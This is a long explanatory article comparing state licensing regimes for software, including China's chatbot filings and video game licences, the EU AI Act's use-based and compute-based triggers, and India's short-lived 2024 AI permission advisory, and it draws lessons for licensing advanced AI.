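# Licensing regimes for software in other countries, and what they teach about overseeing advanced AI

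## What it means to license software

A licensing regime for software is a body of law that forbids the sale or public offer of certain programs until a regulator, or an assessor the state recognises, has cleared them. Such regimes cover slot machines, video games, medical software and the control systems of cars, and in China they also cover chatbots. Before a Chinese company can open a chatbot to the public, it must submit a filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, with a security self-assessment, a list of the keywords the service blocks and a set of test questions. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it issues a number, and some app stores refuse new products that lack one. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), a company that fails to complete the procedure can face a blocked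 launch or a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

In computing, "licence" usually means a copyright licence, which is the owner's permission to copy or run a program on certain terms. Here it means permission from the state, without which an activity is unlawful even if the code's owner allows it. For example, a Chinese start-up can download a free model whose owner lets anyone build on it, but it still has no right to open a public chatbot until it has dealt with the regulator.

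A licence is "an act of exclusion", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants rights to radio frequencies. But the exclusion usually comes with duties. The English Parliament began to license alehouses in 1552 to curb "abuses and disorders", and the licence made publicans answerable for their customers' behaviour.

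### The ladder of control

A state can involve itself in a software release in several ways, and outright approval is only one of them. The table lists them from least to most involved. The quickest way to tell where a regime belongs in the table is to ask what happens if the authority never answers.

| Rung | Software example | Who decides | Does silence or refusal block launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
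| Notification | An algorithmic tool in a British government department | The department | No |
| Registration | A Chinese app that calls a model someone else has filed | The regulator, which records the app without a full review | A missing entry does |
| Self-declared conformity | A system that ranks job applicants, under the EU's AI Act | The maker | No answer is needed, but selling without the declaration is unlawful |
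| Third-party certification | Most diagnostic software in the EU | An outside assessor | Yes |
| Product approval | A video game in China | The press and publication regulator | Yes |
| Licence of the firm | A supplier of gambling software in Great Britain | The Gambling Commission | Yes, for everything the firm supplies |

Since February 2024, British central government departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting the public. About eighty records were online by 2025. Nobody reviews a record before the tool goes live, and Pi and colleagues found no formal penalty for failing to publish one. Each department decides when a change to a tool is large enough to require an updated record. The records give the public information that journalists and campaigners can use to challenge departments.

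Registration means submitting information to an official. In China, the lighter procedure, called registration (*dengji*), gives a record and a company contact to the regulator, which does not judge the merits beforehand. These names are a poor guide to strictness. China's heavier procedure is called filing (*beian*, roughly "putting on record"), yet no public chatbot may lawfully launch without it. Britain's register is mandatory but does not block anything.

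Under self-declared conformity, the maker has to do a good deal more, while the state does almost nothing before launch. The maker checks its own product against the legal requirements, keeps the evidence and signs a declaration. An authority may demand that evidence later, and the maker faces penalties for a false declaration. Under third-party certification, an outside assessor judges whether the product meets the requirements. In the EU the assessor is a "notified body", an independent organisation, often a private company, designated by a member state. The maker pays the assessor's fees, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to keep the maker content, but the maker cannot sell the product without the certificate.

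Under product approval, the state itself decides. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving advanced AI models much as the United States approves aircraft, defines approval as explicit consent from the regulator, based on experiments on the product itself. For a new aeroplane, the manufacturer proposes a design, works out a set of ground and flight tests with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and receives approval once the agency has verified the results. This "type approval" covers every aircraft built to that design. The factory needs a separate certificate, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes as "approval to manufacture duplicate products under an FAA-approved type design". Software can skip that stage because copies of a program are identical to the original. Approval of the design therefore covers every copy, at least until the first update.

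Even medicines did not always need explicit approval. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and if the agency did not respond, the drug could go on sale. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety. The default outcome matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Automatic approval lets products reach the public that officials had no time to review. Requiring explicit approval prevents this, but it also lets officials keep a product off the market for months without giving a reason, and the applicant may have no decision to appeal.

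Unlike these, a licence of the firm concerns the people behind the product. The Gambling Commission looks at a company's ownership, finances and competence. Its licence then covers games the company has not yet written, and losing it closes the whole business, a much heavier threat than losing approval for one game. But a sound company can still ship a faulty game, so gambling regulators generally want the product tested too. The FCC likewise licenses the broadcaster and separately sets limits for any device that emits a radio signal. The Brookings essay gives the example of a Tickle Me Elmo doll, which had to meet those limits.

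The same essay argues that requiring companies to hold licences protects incumbents. The FCC administers more than three million licences, and its former chairman saw the commercial ones go from serving the public interest to protecting their holders. Part of this objection is specific to radio, where two stations in one town cannot share a frequency, so each licence shuts somebody out. A software regulator could license every company that meets the standard, but the cost of meeting it would still favour large companies, which can bear it more easily than small ones.

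A state can also introduce licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines this approach for training runs, the long and expensive computations that produce an AI model. Companies would first notify the government of the largest planned runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission to start it.

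### Before release and after it

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a common drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous, and it contained a toxic compound found in antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments. *Certified Safe* recounts that more than 100 people had died by the time they retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. In response, a 1938 law required evidence of safety before sale.

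Recalls, fines and lawsuits apply after a product has reached people. The prospect of paying for harm gives a company a reason to test beforehand, but that reason weakens when the possible harm exceeds anything the company could pay, or when victims cannot trace their injury to the product. Requiring approval before release does not depend on this incentive. However, it delays harmless products along with dangerous ones, and the regulator must decide without evidence from public use.

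This last point is serious for software. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the company works hard to prevent risks before deployment but cannot anticipate every abuse or failure, so it releases models gradually and learns from how people use them. Altman is right that a company cannot anticipate every problem, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in defending gradual release. Because some problems appear only in use, even strict regimes keep powers for after launch. The CAC, for instance, requires companies to report changes to their filed information within ten working days.

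### Why software is hard to license

The FDA could track down 234 gallons because the supply was limited. A program is a file that can be copied for free, so once it has spread there is no fixed stock to seize. The Brookings essay compares freely downloadable AI models with pirate radio stations, which the FCC hunts with direction-finding vehicles. If anything, the comparison understates the regulator's difficulty, because those vehicles follow a station's broadcast signal and a model running on a laptop sends out no such signal.

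Software sellers are also harder to regulate when they are abroad. Imported slot machines have to pass through a port, but a foreign company can serve customers from computers in its own country. China's rules formally cover foreign AI services that the public in China can use, but the CAC cannot readily visit a provider's office in another country. The practical option is to put pressure on companies within its reach, such as the app stores that ask for a filing number.

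A software company may update its product every week, whereas an approved type of aeroplane stays much the same for years. If the program runs on the company's own servers, the customer may not notice the change. A regulator that requires a new approval for each change will hold up security fixes along with everything else, but if it allows changes without review, it will soon be vouching for a product it has never examined.

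Testing is the hardest problem because even simple software can have too many possible inputs to try. A routine that only combines two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers don't need to test a bridge at every load because loads vary smoothly, so a bridge that holds at 50 tonnes and at 100 will normally hold at 75. Software offers no such assurance, since a single changed character can send a program down a different path.

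A chatbot has even more possible inputs. If it reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, a message of only twenty fragments can take about 10<sup>94</sup> forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try, so testers can only check a sample. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving its GPT-4 model before release, and Altman reported that it refused over 99% of requests for forbidden content. Even at a 99% refusal rate, 10,000 of every million attempts would succeed, and people who want the forbidden content will look for the phrasings that work.

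These difficulties vary with the kind of software. A slot machine stands in a known building, and the regulator can freeze the version it runs. The most advanced AI models are in some ways easier to find than an ordinary app because, as *Certified Safe* points out, few companies can make the large investments needed to build them. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can also correct or withdraw it for everyone at once. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

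### The call to license AI

On 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, a US Senate subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what Congress should do about AI. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should require one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Asked later for concrete reforms, he first proposed a new agency that would license any "effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits.

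Altman was asking for several rungs of the ladder at once. A revocable licence for an "effort" sounds like a licence of the firm, the tests are a form of product approval, and the audits bring in outside assessors. His written testimony was even less specific, calling for "licensing or registration requirements", which differ greatly in what they can stop. He did limit the proposal, telling the senators that the case for licensing lay in the much more powerful systems to come, not in what models could do at the time.

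The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI, though she conceded, when Graham pressed her, that some tools might need a licence.

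Two years later, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with his earlier advice. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had also backed licensing in 2023, joined him in urging a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). The idea returned in 2026, first as voluntary government review of new models and then in a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) describes as a full licensing regime.

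Anyone who drafts a software licensing law faces the same problems in roughly the same order. The law must define which software and which companies it covers. It needs an application procedure and tests with meaningful results. An official, an outside assessor or the maker has to carry out or check those tests. The law must also specify what is being approved, perhaps one exact version of the code, and how to treat the next version. Finally, the regulator needs a way to enforce the law against companies that never applied, including those in other countries.

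## Deciding which software is covered

Any licensing law's definition of the software it covers will be wrong about some products. It is over-inclusive if it covers software that poses little danger, and under-inclusive if it leaves dangerous software out. A precise definition can still make either error. If the law uses a numerical threshold or a list, a company can work out for itself whether it needs clearance, but it can also design its product to fall just outside the definition. If the law uses a vague phrase, the regulator can interpret it broadly, which makes the law harder to evade but also means that a company may not know it needs clearance until an official says so.

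Governments have based AI rules on how the software affects the public, what its developer intends it for, how much computation went into it, or whether the developer has finished testing it.

### Effect on the public

China requires providers to make a filing if their systems have "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". The rules do not define either phrase. Both fit a news feed or social network, where a change to the ranking can alter what millions of people read or help a crowd gather. But Pi and colleagues found that in practice the requirement applies to every AI service open to the public in China, including image generators and programming interfaces that ordinary users can reach. The CAC decides whether a service can influence public opinion, even if the provider disagrees.

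The working test is therefore whether the public can use the service. Officials settled on this test for generative AI in 2023. Their first draft covered more than public services, but after companies and academics commented on it, they exempted research and in-house business uses, which left the industry more room to grow. Some firms that sell to businesses are still covered. About 20% of entries in the register are for firms that supply generative AI to other companies as technical support.

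Such a broad reading covers a lot of harmless software, such as a recipe chatbot that is open to the public but unlikely to mobilise anyone. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had registered only one. Few of these small providers can have much influence on public opinion, yet each had to prepare a filing.

The test also misses powerful software that the public never uses. A company could train a model that finds security holes in banks' computers and give it to twenty employees without having to file anything. This gap hardly matters for controlling what people read and watch, which is a central aim of the Chinese rules, but it would be serious in a law against cyberattacks, because a few people can carry one out.

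### Intended use

The EU's AI Act starts from what the software is for. A system can count as "high-risk" if it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Medical devices and products under EU cybersecurity law also have their own risk classes.

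The same program can therefore be high-risk for one customer and not for another. Software that sorts text by relevance is not on the list when a shop uses it to organise complaints, but it is when the maker sells it for ranking job applications, regardless of the buyer's size.

The maker decides first whether its software is covered, because the intended use is whatever the maker describes in its instructions and advertising. It may also conclude that a system in a listed area is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate applications. Companies therefore have a reason to understate what their products are for. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. But the Commission also lists a lighter registration burden for exempt systems among its simplifications of the Act, which may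 leave outsiders with less information for spotting false exemptions.

A list also depends on what its drafters foresee. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk but had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the member states' governments added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

In 2026 the EU postponed the start of its rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027, and its rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did so partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies would follow.

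### Technical scale

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the AI Act sorts these models by size instead. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by every token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

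6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is nearly four times the threshold and matches the estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The great advantage of this trigger is that developers know early whether they will meet it. Companies have to reserve computing power for a large training run in advance, so they can tell before the model exists that they will meet the threshold. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes notification even earlier, when the company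 commits the resources.

A company whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra safety duties but does not need permission to launch it. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, while the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

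Outsiders have trouble checking which models are over the threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated to be over it and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation of training compute, so Epoch often estimated it from test scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For a model near the threshold, the Commission depends heavily on what the developer reports.

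Training compute is only a rough guide to ability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is over the threshold. Epoch AI believes OpenAI's later o4-mini is probably under it, although o4-mini is far better at mathematics. This is partly because o4-mini does much of its computation while working out an answer, which a count of training operations leaves out.

### The threshold and falling costs

If AI keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold may not last long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The pace depends heavily on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates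 ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

But these are the costs of running a finished model, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) explains, while the AI Act counts the operations used to train it. If chips halve in price, a training run costs less but takes just as many operations. A 13-fold yearly fall in running costs therefore doesn't weaken the threshold at the same rate.

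Better training methods erode the threshold by letting a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers at the same group estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. If that pace has held, then two years after a model is trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a developer could match it with about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the point at which the developer must notify anyone.

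Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, one of the models on which Epoch AI checked its method, is a possible example. It took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, but its test scores suggested a model trained on about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That puts it below the line by its actual training but above it by its apparent ability, though the difference is within the method's usual error and so proves little by itself.

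The biggest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, took about 22 times as many operations as training GPT-4. As more developers use this much computation, models that are no longer remarkable will also exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

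Raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> would give the Commission fewer models to supervise, but it would exempt models that are just as capable as when the law covered them, and efficient smaller models would be even further below the line. The EU AI Act recommends using benchmarks alongside compute. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a suggestion by researchers at the Commission's own research centre to count a model's users as well. Benchmarks track ability more closely and user numbers track exposure, but nobody can measure either before the model is trained, so compute is still useful as an early warning. The American term "covered frontier model" reflects the same wish to single out the most capable systems.

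### Stage of development

In early 2024, as India's general election approached, a journalist asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, said the chatbot's response directly violated India's internet rules and criminal law. On 1 March his ministry, known as MeitY, issued an advisory to online "intermediaries or platforms".

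The advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms* (2024), covered any "under-testing / unreliable" AI model, software or algorithm. Companies needed the government's "explicit permission" to offer these to users on the "Indian Internet", and had to label the output as possibly unreliable. The ministry also told companies to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process, and to mark synthetic media so that its origin could be traced. It told them to comply immediately and report back within 15 days, and warned that breaches of the underlying law could lead to prosecution.

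The ministry probably lacked the power to require this permission. The advisory referred to India's Information Technology Act of 2000 and to 2021 rules on the care online intermediaries must take over unlawful content. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, points out that an Indian advisory has no statutory force and can only explain existing law, and that this one cited no power to require prior approval. In addition, 17 court petitions were challenging the 2021 rules.

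Companies also could not tell whether they were covered. "Under-testing" and "unreliable" had no legal definition, and India had no testing standard and no recognised laboratory that could declare an AI product adequately tested, as the lawyer Tripathy (2024) observes in *Analysis*. There was no application procedure. Applicants might have had to give a demonstration or undergo a stress test, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

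Start-ups protested that only giant corporations could afford the testing and the approval process. IPRMENTLAW (2024) reported that Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. He added that asking for permission would protect a platform from liability if an under-tested product caused harm. But the law did not define "platform", and Sinha asked why small companies should go without this protection if permission was a kind of insurance.

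On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the status report but kept the labels, the warnings to users, and the demands about bias and elections. India's licensing of under-tested AI had formally lasted two weeks. The country has not returned to the idea, and its later AI governance guidelines rely on existing laws and regulators, Mondaq reports.

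Better drafting could have fixed the missing definitions and procedure, but stage of development would still be an awkward way to decide which software is covered. Even the most widely used AI tools keep changing and make errors, so a strict official could call all of them unreliable. A lenient official would have to rely on the developer's description, which rewards a company for declaring its product finished and penalises one that honestly labels it experimental. A thoroughly tested model can still be dangerous, perhaps because it does exactly what a criminal asks.

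### One chatbot under four rules

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells it only to businesses, whose staff use it to draft letters. A year later, the company opens the chatbot to the public. It then fine-tunes a version, training it further on specialised examples, and sells that version to employers for ranking job applicants. The table shows whether each rule would cover the product, using the Indian rule as it stood on 1 March 2024.

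| Trigger | Sold only to businesses | Opened to the public | Fine-tuned for hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the public (China) | Usually not | Yes | Usually not, if only employers use it |
| Intended use (EU list) | No | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Technical scale (EU threshold) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the original model |
| Stage of development (India) | Unclear | Only if "under-testing" or "unreliable" | Unclear |

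In China, the company has to file when it opens the chatbot to the public, even though the software hasn't changed. If a business customer had already built a public service on it, the company might have had to file earlier, as a supplier of technical support. The hiring version could affect people's livelihoods far more than the public chatbot does, but it may not need its own filing because applicants never use it.

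The EU's list reverses the order. Selling the chatbot to a single employer for ranking applicants adds high-risk duties, but opening it to millions of people does not. If an employer repurposed the ordinary chatbot for hiring on its own, the employer would take on the provider's obligations, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

The compute threshold covers the underlying model throughout, but it does not take account of the change of use. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the threshold. In India, the company could have argued that a year of business use had tested the chatbot well enough for the public, an official could have replied that the hiring version was new and untested, and nothing in the advisory would have settled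 the disagreement.

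## China's permits for websites and video games

A company that launches a chatbot in China needs ordinary internet permits as well as clearance for the AI, because the chatbot reaches the public through a website or an app. The website permits date from 2000 and mostly establish who is running the service. Video games need a further licence, and officials examine the game itself before issuing it. This makes the game licence the older permit most similar to China's AI approvals. The regulator has twice stopped issuing game licences, each time for most of a year.

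### Website permits

The *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), measures on internet information services from China's cabinet, the State Council, divide websites into two groups. Sites that offer free public information need a filing, and sites that charge their users need a commercial licence. Running a site without the required filing or licence is unlawful.

The filing is easy to complete, since the owner only states who runs the site, its address and what it offers. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005), last revised in 2024, gives the provincial communications office 20 working days to accept a complete application and issue a number, which the site must display on its home page. If documents are missing, the office must reject the application and explain why within the same 20 days. Sites about news, education or medicine also need approval from the authority for that field.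 The procedure is called *beian*, the same name used for the much more demanding filing for AI.

A company applying for the commercial licence must present a business plan, a technical plan and its security arrangements. The 2011 text of the State Council's measures gave officials 60 days to decide and required written reasons for a refusal. An unlicensed site risked a fine of three to five times its illegal gains, or between 100,000 and 1 million yuan if it had gained little or nothing. The State Council revised the measures again, effective 20 January 2025, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2025).

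Foreign investors face additional limits. The 2011 text required a commercial provider to get the ministry's consent before forming a joint venture with a foreign partner or listing its shares. It left the size of the foreign stake to other laws, and telecoms rules long capped that stake at 50% for most services. The 2016 rules on online publishing, which cover games, bar any company with foreign investment from publishing.

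Hosting companies, which rent servers and connections to websites, do much of the enforcement. A host may submit a filing for its customer, but not if it knows or should know that the details are false. It may not connect an unfiled site, and it must cut off any site that the authorities order closed. A host that breaks these rules pays a fine of 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500. The fine is small, but hosts can easily check filings because the ministry publishes them, and officials can supervise the hosts instead of pursuing every website owner.

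A filing identifies who runs a site but gives officials little information about what the site offers. In October 2024 inspectors in the city of Xiamen examined a website that offered an air-combat game. According to the Xiamen culture-market enforcement team's *张某未经批准擅自上网出版网络游戏案*, they found the operator's name in the filing database, then searched the game regulator's list for a licence and found none. The filing made the operator easy to identify, but he had already been running the game on a rented Huawei server since January 2023.

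### How a game gets its number

The game licence is a publication number, called a *banhao* in Chinese. A publisher applies to the publishing authority in its province. If the province agrees, it passes the application to the National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA), which makes the final decision. The NPPA posts approved games on its website, and the company has to display the number with the game.

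A foreign studio cannot apply by itself. An imported game needs a Chinese publisher with the right to publish online games and an operator with the commercial internet licence, according to *中国のゲームに関する市場調査* (2026), a market survey by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. One company can fill both roles if it holds both permits. For the American game *Diablo IV*, the publisher was the digital arm of a publishing group in Zhejiang, and the operator belonged to NetEase, China's second-largest games company.

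The application for an imported game includes at least ten screenshots, video of the game, its full script in Chinese and a list of the words it blocks. Reviewers also receive accounts to play the game and a separate account to test the system that limits children's playing time. They therefore examine a working product, although nobody can foresee everything players might do or say in an online game.

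The reviewers look for excessive violence and sexual content, among other things. The State Council's measures also forbid material that harms national unity or honour, spreads rumours or promotes superstition. A studio cannot tell from these categories how much blood is allowed, or when a ghost story counts as promoting superstition.

The NPPA officially has 80 working days, or about four months, to review an imported game. This period starts when the NPPA accepts the documents, so it excludes the time the province takes. Caixin's *Video Game Studios in Crisis After Government Freezes Market* (2018) put the usual wait at about three months for a Chinese game and six to ten months for an imported one.

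The number is tied to particular details of the game, so a company has to request an amendment to change the name or publisher, or to release the game on another platform. The publisher of *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese hit, added the Xbox to the game's licence after it had been on sale for PlayStation 5 and PC for a year, according to Niko Partners' *China's video game regulator NPPA approves 156 video games in September 2025* (2025). That month's list contained nine amendments, too few to include every update to online games, which change constantly. The list covers changes to the facts on the licence, and a game's content can change a great deal while its name, publisher and platform stay the same.

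### Approvals since 2018

| Year | Games approved | Foreign games among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,095 | — |
| 2019 | 1,365 | — |
| 2022 | About 500 | None until December |
| 2023 | 1,075 | 98 |
| 2024 | 1,416 | 110 |
| 2025 | 1,771 | 95 |
| 2026, to 23 July | 1,147 | 37 |

The figures for 2018 and 2025 come from *China Approves 1,771 Games in 2025, Highest Since 2018* (Santra, 2025). JETRO's copy of the regulator's 2025 import list also has 95 titles. *China approves 105 online video games* (Kurtenbach, 2023) reported the regulator's own figures for 2023. The 2022 total is approximate. The NPPA approved more than 300 games between April and September, none in October and 70 in November, then issued a final list in December.

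In July 2026 the research firm Niko Partners expected game approvals for the year to pass 2,000 (*China approves 197 video games in July 2026*, 2026). The pace has held up since then. The NPPA approved 212 games in November, seven of them foreign (Li, *11月份205款国产游戏获批*, 2026).

Licensing has recovered from the freezes but remains slower than it was before them. Comparing annual totals with 2018 understates the difference, because the regulator approved nothing from about the end of March until December that year. Nearly all of the 2,095 approvals in 2018 must therefore date from the first three months, a rate of more than 600 a month, compared with an average of 148 a month in 2025. The slower pace is consistent with the cap on the number of online games that the regulator announced in 2018.

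Foreign studios have gained little from the growth. Their share of approvals fell from 9% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and to 3% in the first seven months of 2026. The lists do not show how many foreign games applied, so the decline could reflect fewer applications or stricter treatment.

### The two freezes

The first freeze started during a government reorganisation. PC Gamer's *China freezes all game license approvals*, citing Bloomberg, described departments without clear leadership, whose officials were reluctant to risk approving new products. They had reason to be cautious, since an official may be blamed for approving an offensive game but is unlikely to be noticed for delaying a harmless one.

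The regulator later said it would cap the number of games and explore limits on children's playing time, partly to protect their eyesight. Horti reported in *China is licensing new games again, ending a nine-month freeze* that approvals resumed in December 2018 after nine months, with 80 games on the first list and about 5,000 waiting. Clearing that backlog would have taken more than sixty lists of that size.

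The regulator never announced the second freeze. It normally published approvals every month, but stopped after July 2021. KrASIA's *Game over?* reported in late 2021 that officials had given no reason. Some seven months into the freeze, Jiang's *China gaming crackdown* found that they had still given no guidance on when approvals would resume. Approvals resumed on 11 April 2022 with 45 Chinese games, according to RADII's *Industry Insider Recounts Impact of China's Now-lifted Video Game Freeze*. Approvals for foreign games did not resume until December.

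Tencent, the world's largest games company, went 18 months without a major licence. HKFP, a Hong Kong news site, reported that the wait ended in November 2022, although a Tencent subsidiary had received approval for a free educational game that September.

### What the freezes cost

Tencent launched about 50 games in 2017 but only 26 in the first ten months of 2018, and its shares fell by around 25% that year. Smaller companies were more vulnerable. One executive told Caixin that some start-ups had invested heavily in a single game and could not release it to see whether it would sell. Caixin also found at least ten listed companies whose revenue had dropped by more than 20% in the first half of 2018. The freeze covered only half of that period, so it cannot explain the whole decline.

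*Securities Daily*, a state-run newspaper, estimated that around 14,000 games studios and related firms closed during the second freeze, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Around 14,000 studios in China shut down amid ongoing licensing freeze*. The newspaper also estimated that 18,000 gaming companies had closed in 2020, when the NPPA was issuing licences, so many of the 14,000 would probably have closed anyway.

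Revenue is a better measure of the whole industry, though not of individual studios. According to JETRO, the Chinese games market grew by 23% in 2017 and 5% in 2018. It grew by 6% in 2021, then shrank by 10% in 2022, to 266 billion yuan. Companies often hold approved games in reserve and keep earning from old ones, so a freeze can take months to affect sales. The economy was also slowing in 2022 (Cao, 2022, *China video gaming crackdown*), and new limits on children's play had taken effect in September 2021.

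No study seems to separate the effects of the freeze from those of these other causes. The closest is an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of the 2021 Notice on Online Mobile Games* (Bao, 2024), which examines the playing-time rule. Bao compared daily downloads around the date of the rule with the average for the preceding summer. Downloads fell for games that checked players' ages strictly and rose for games that did not, and Bao found no significant effect on share prices. The comparison period was mostly school holidays and the rule took effect as term began, which could account for some of the fall. A licensing freeze would probably do the most damage by leading studios to abandon games or never start them, which the thesis does not measure.

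Large companies had ways around the problem. Tencent's TiMi studio group, for instance, opened studios in Seattle and Los Angeles. KrASIA warned that the failure of small developers could leave the market to a few big ones. But one founder told Caixin in 2018 that the industry had produced too many games and that the surviving studios would make better ones. That may be true of some studios, but a freeze does not select for quality, because a company with bad games can outlast one with good games if it has more savings.

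Scarce licences also created a trade in old ones. The Xiamen enforcement team's *厦门某网络科技公司未经批准擅自上网出版网络游戏案* describes a company that released two unlicensed games under the names and licence numbers of two licensed ones. Officials linked the practice to tighter licensing, which left new games unable to get numbers while old games with no players still held them. The company took in 13,927 yuan and made no profit. In June 2024 the city fined it 69,638 yuan, five times its revenue and the lowest fine the law allowed.

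### Discretion without a deadline

During the freezes, studios with pending applications had no refusal to dispute and no date to plan around. The rules now set an 80-day limit, but it would help only if missing it had consequences. For example, the regulator could be required to explain the delay in writing, or to return the fee and let the applicant go to court.

Chinese rules can be more specific, as the 20-day limit for website filings shows. That limit works because officials only have to check whether the papers are complete. Judging a game takes longer and involves taste and politics, so some discretion is unavoidable. This might explain a delay for one difficult game, but it doesn't explain why thousands of games waited at once.

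Stopping approvals also gives the regulator bargaining power. During the 2021 crackdown, hundreds of game makers pledged to remove "politically harmful" content and enforce the limits on children's play, HKFP reported. A company that needs the NPPA's approval for its next game has a strong reason to run its existing games the way the NPPA wants, even where no rule requires it.

Many Chinese parents share the regulator's concern for children, and it deserves to be taken seriously. The licence helps because reviewers can test a game's playing-time controls before any child uses them. It is less clear whether the controls reduce play. Bao cites a 2023 study by Zendel and colleagues that found no drop in heavy gaming after the 2021 rule, although the researchers could not tell which accounts belonged to children.

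The industry has also recovered. JETRO puts the market at 326 billion yuan in 2024, well above its level before the second freeze. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's online gaming industry delivers robust results* (2026) reports that it grew by another 8.4% in 2025. In Shanghai, game revenue rose by 14% in the first half of 2026, according to the same government's *Shanghai's online game sales revenue exceeds 95 billion yuan in H1* (2026). Companies can evidently prosper under a strict licence when approvals arrive regularly.

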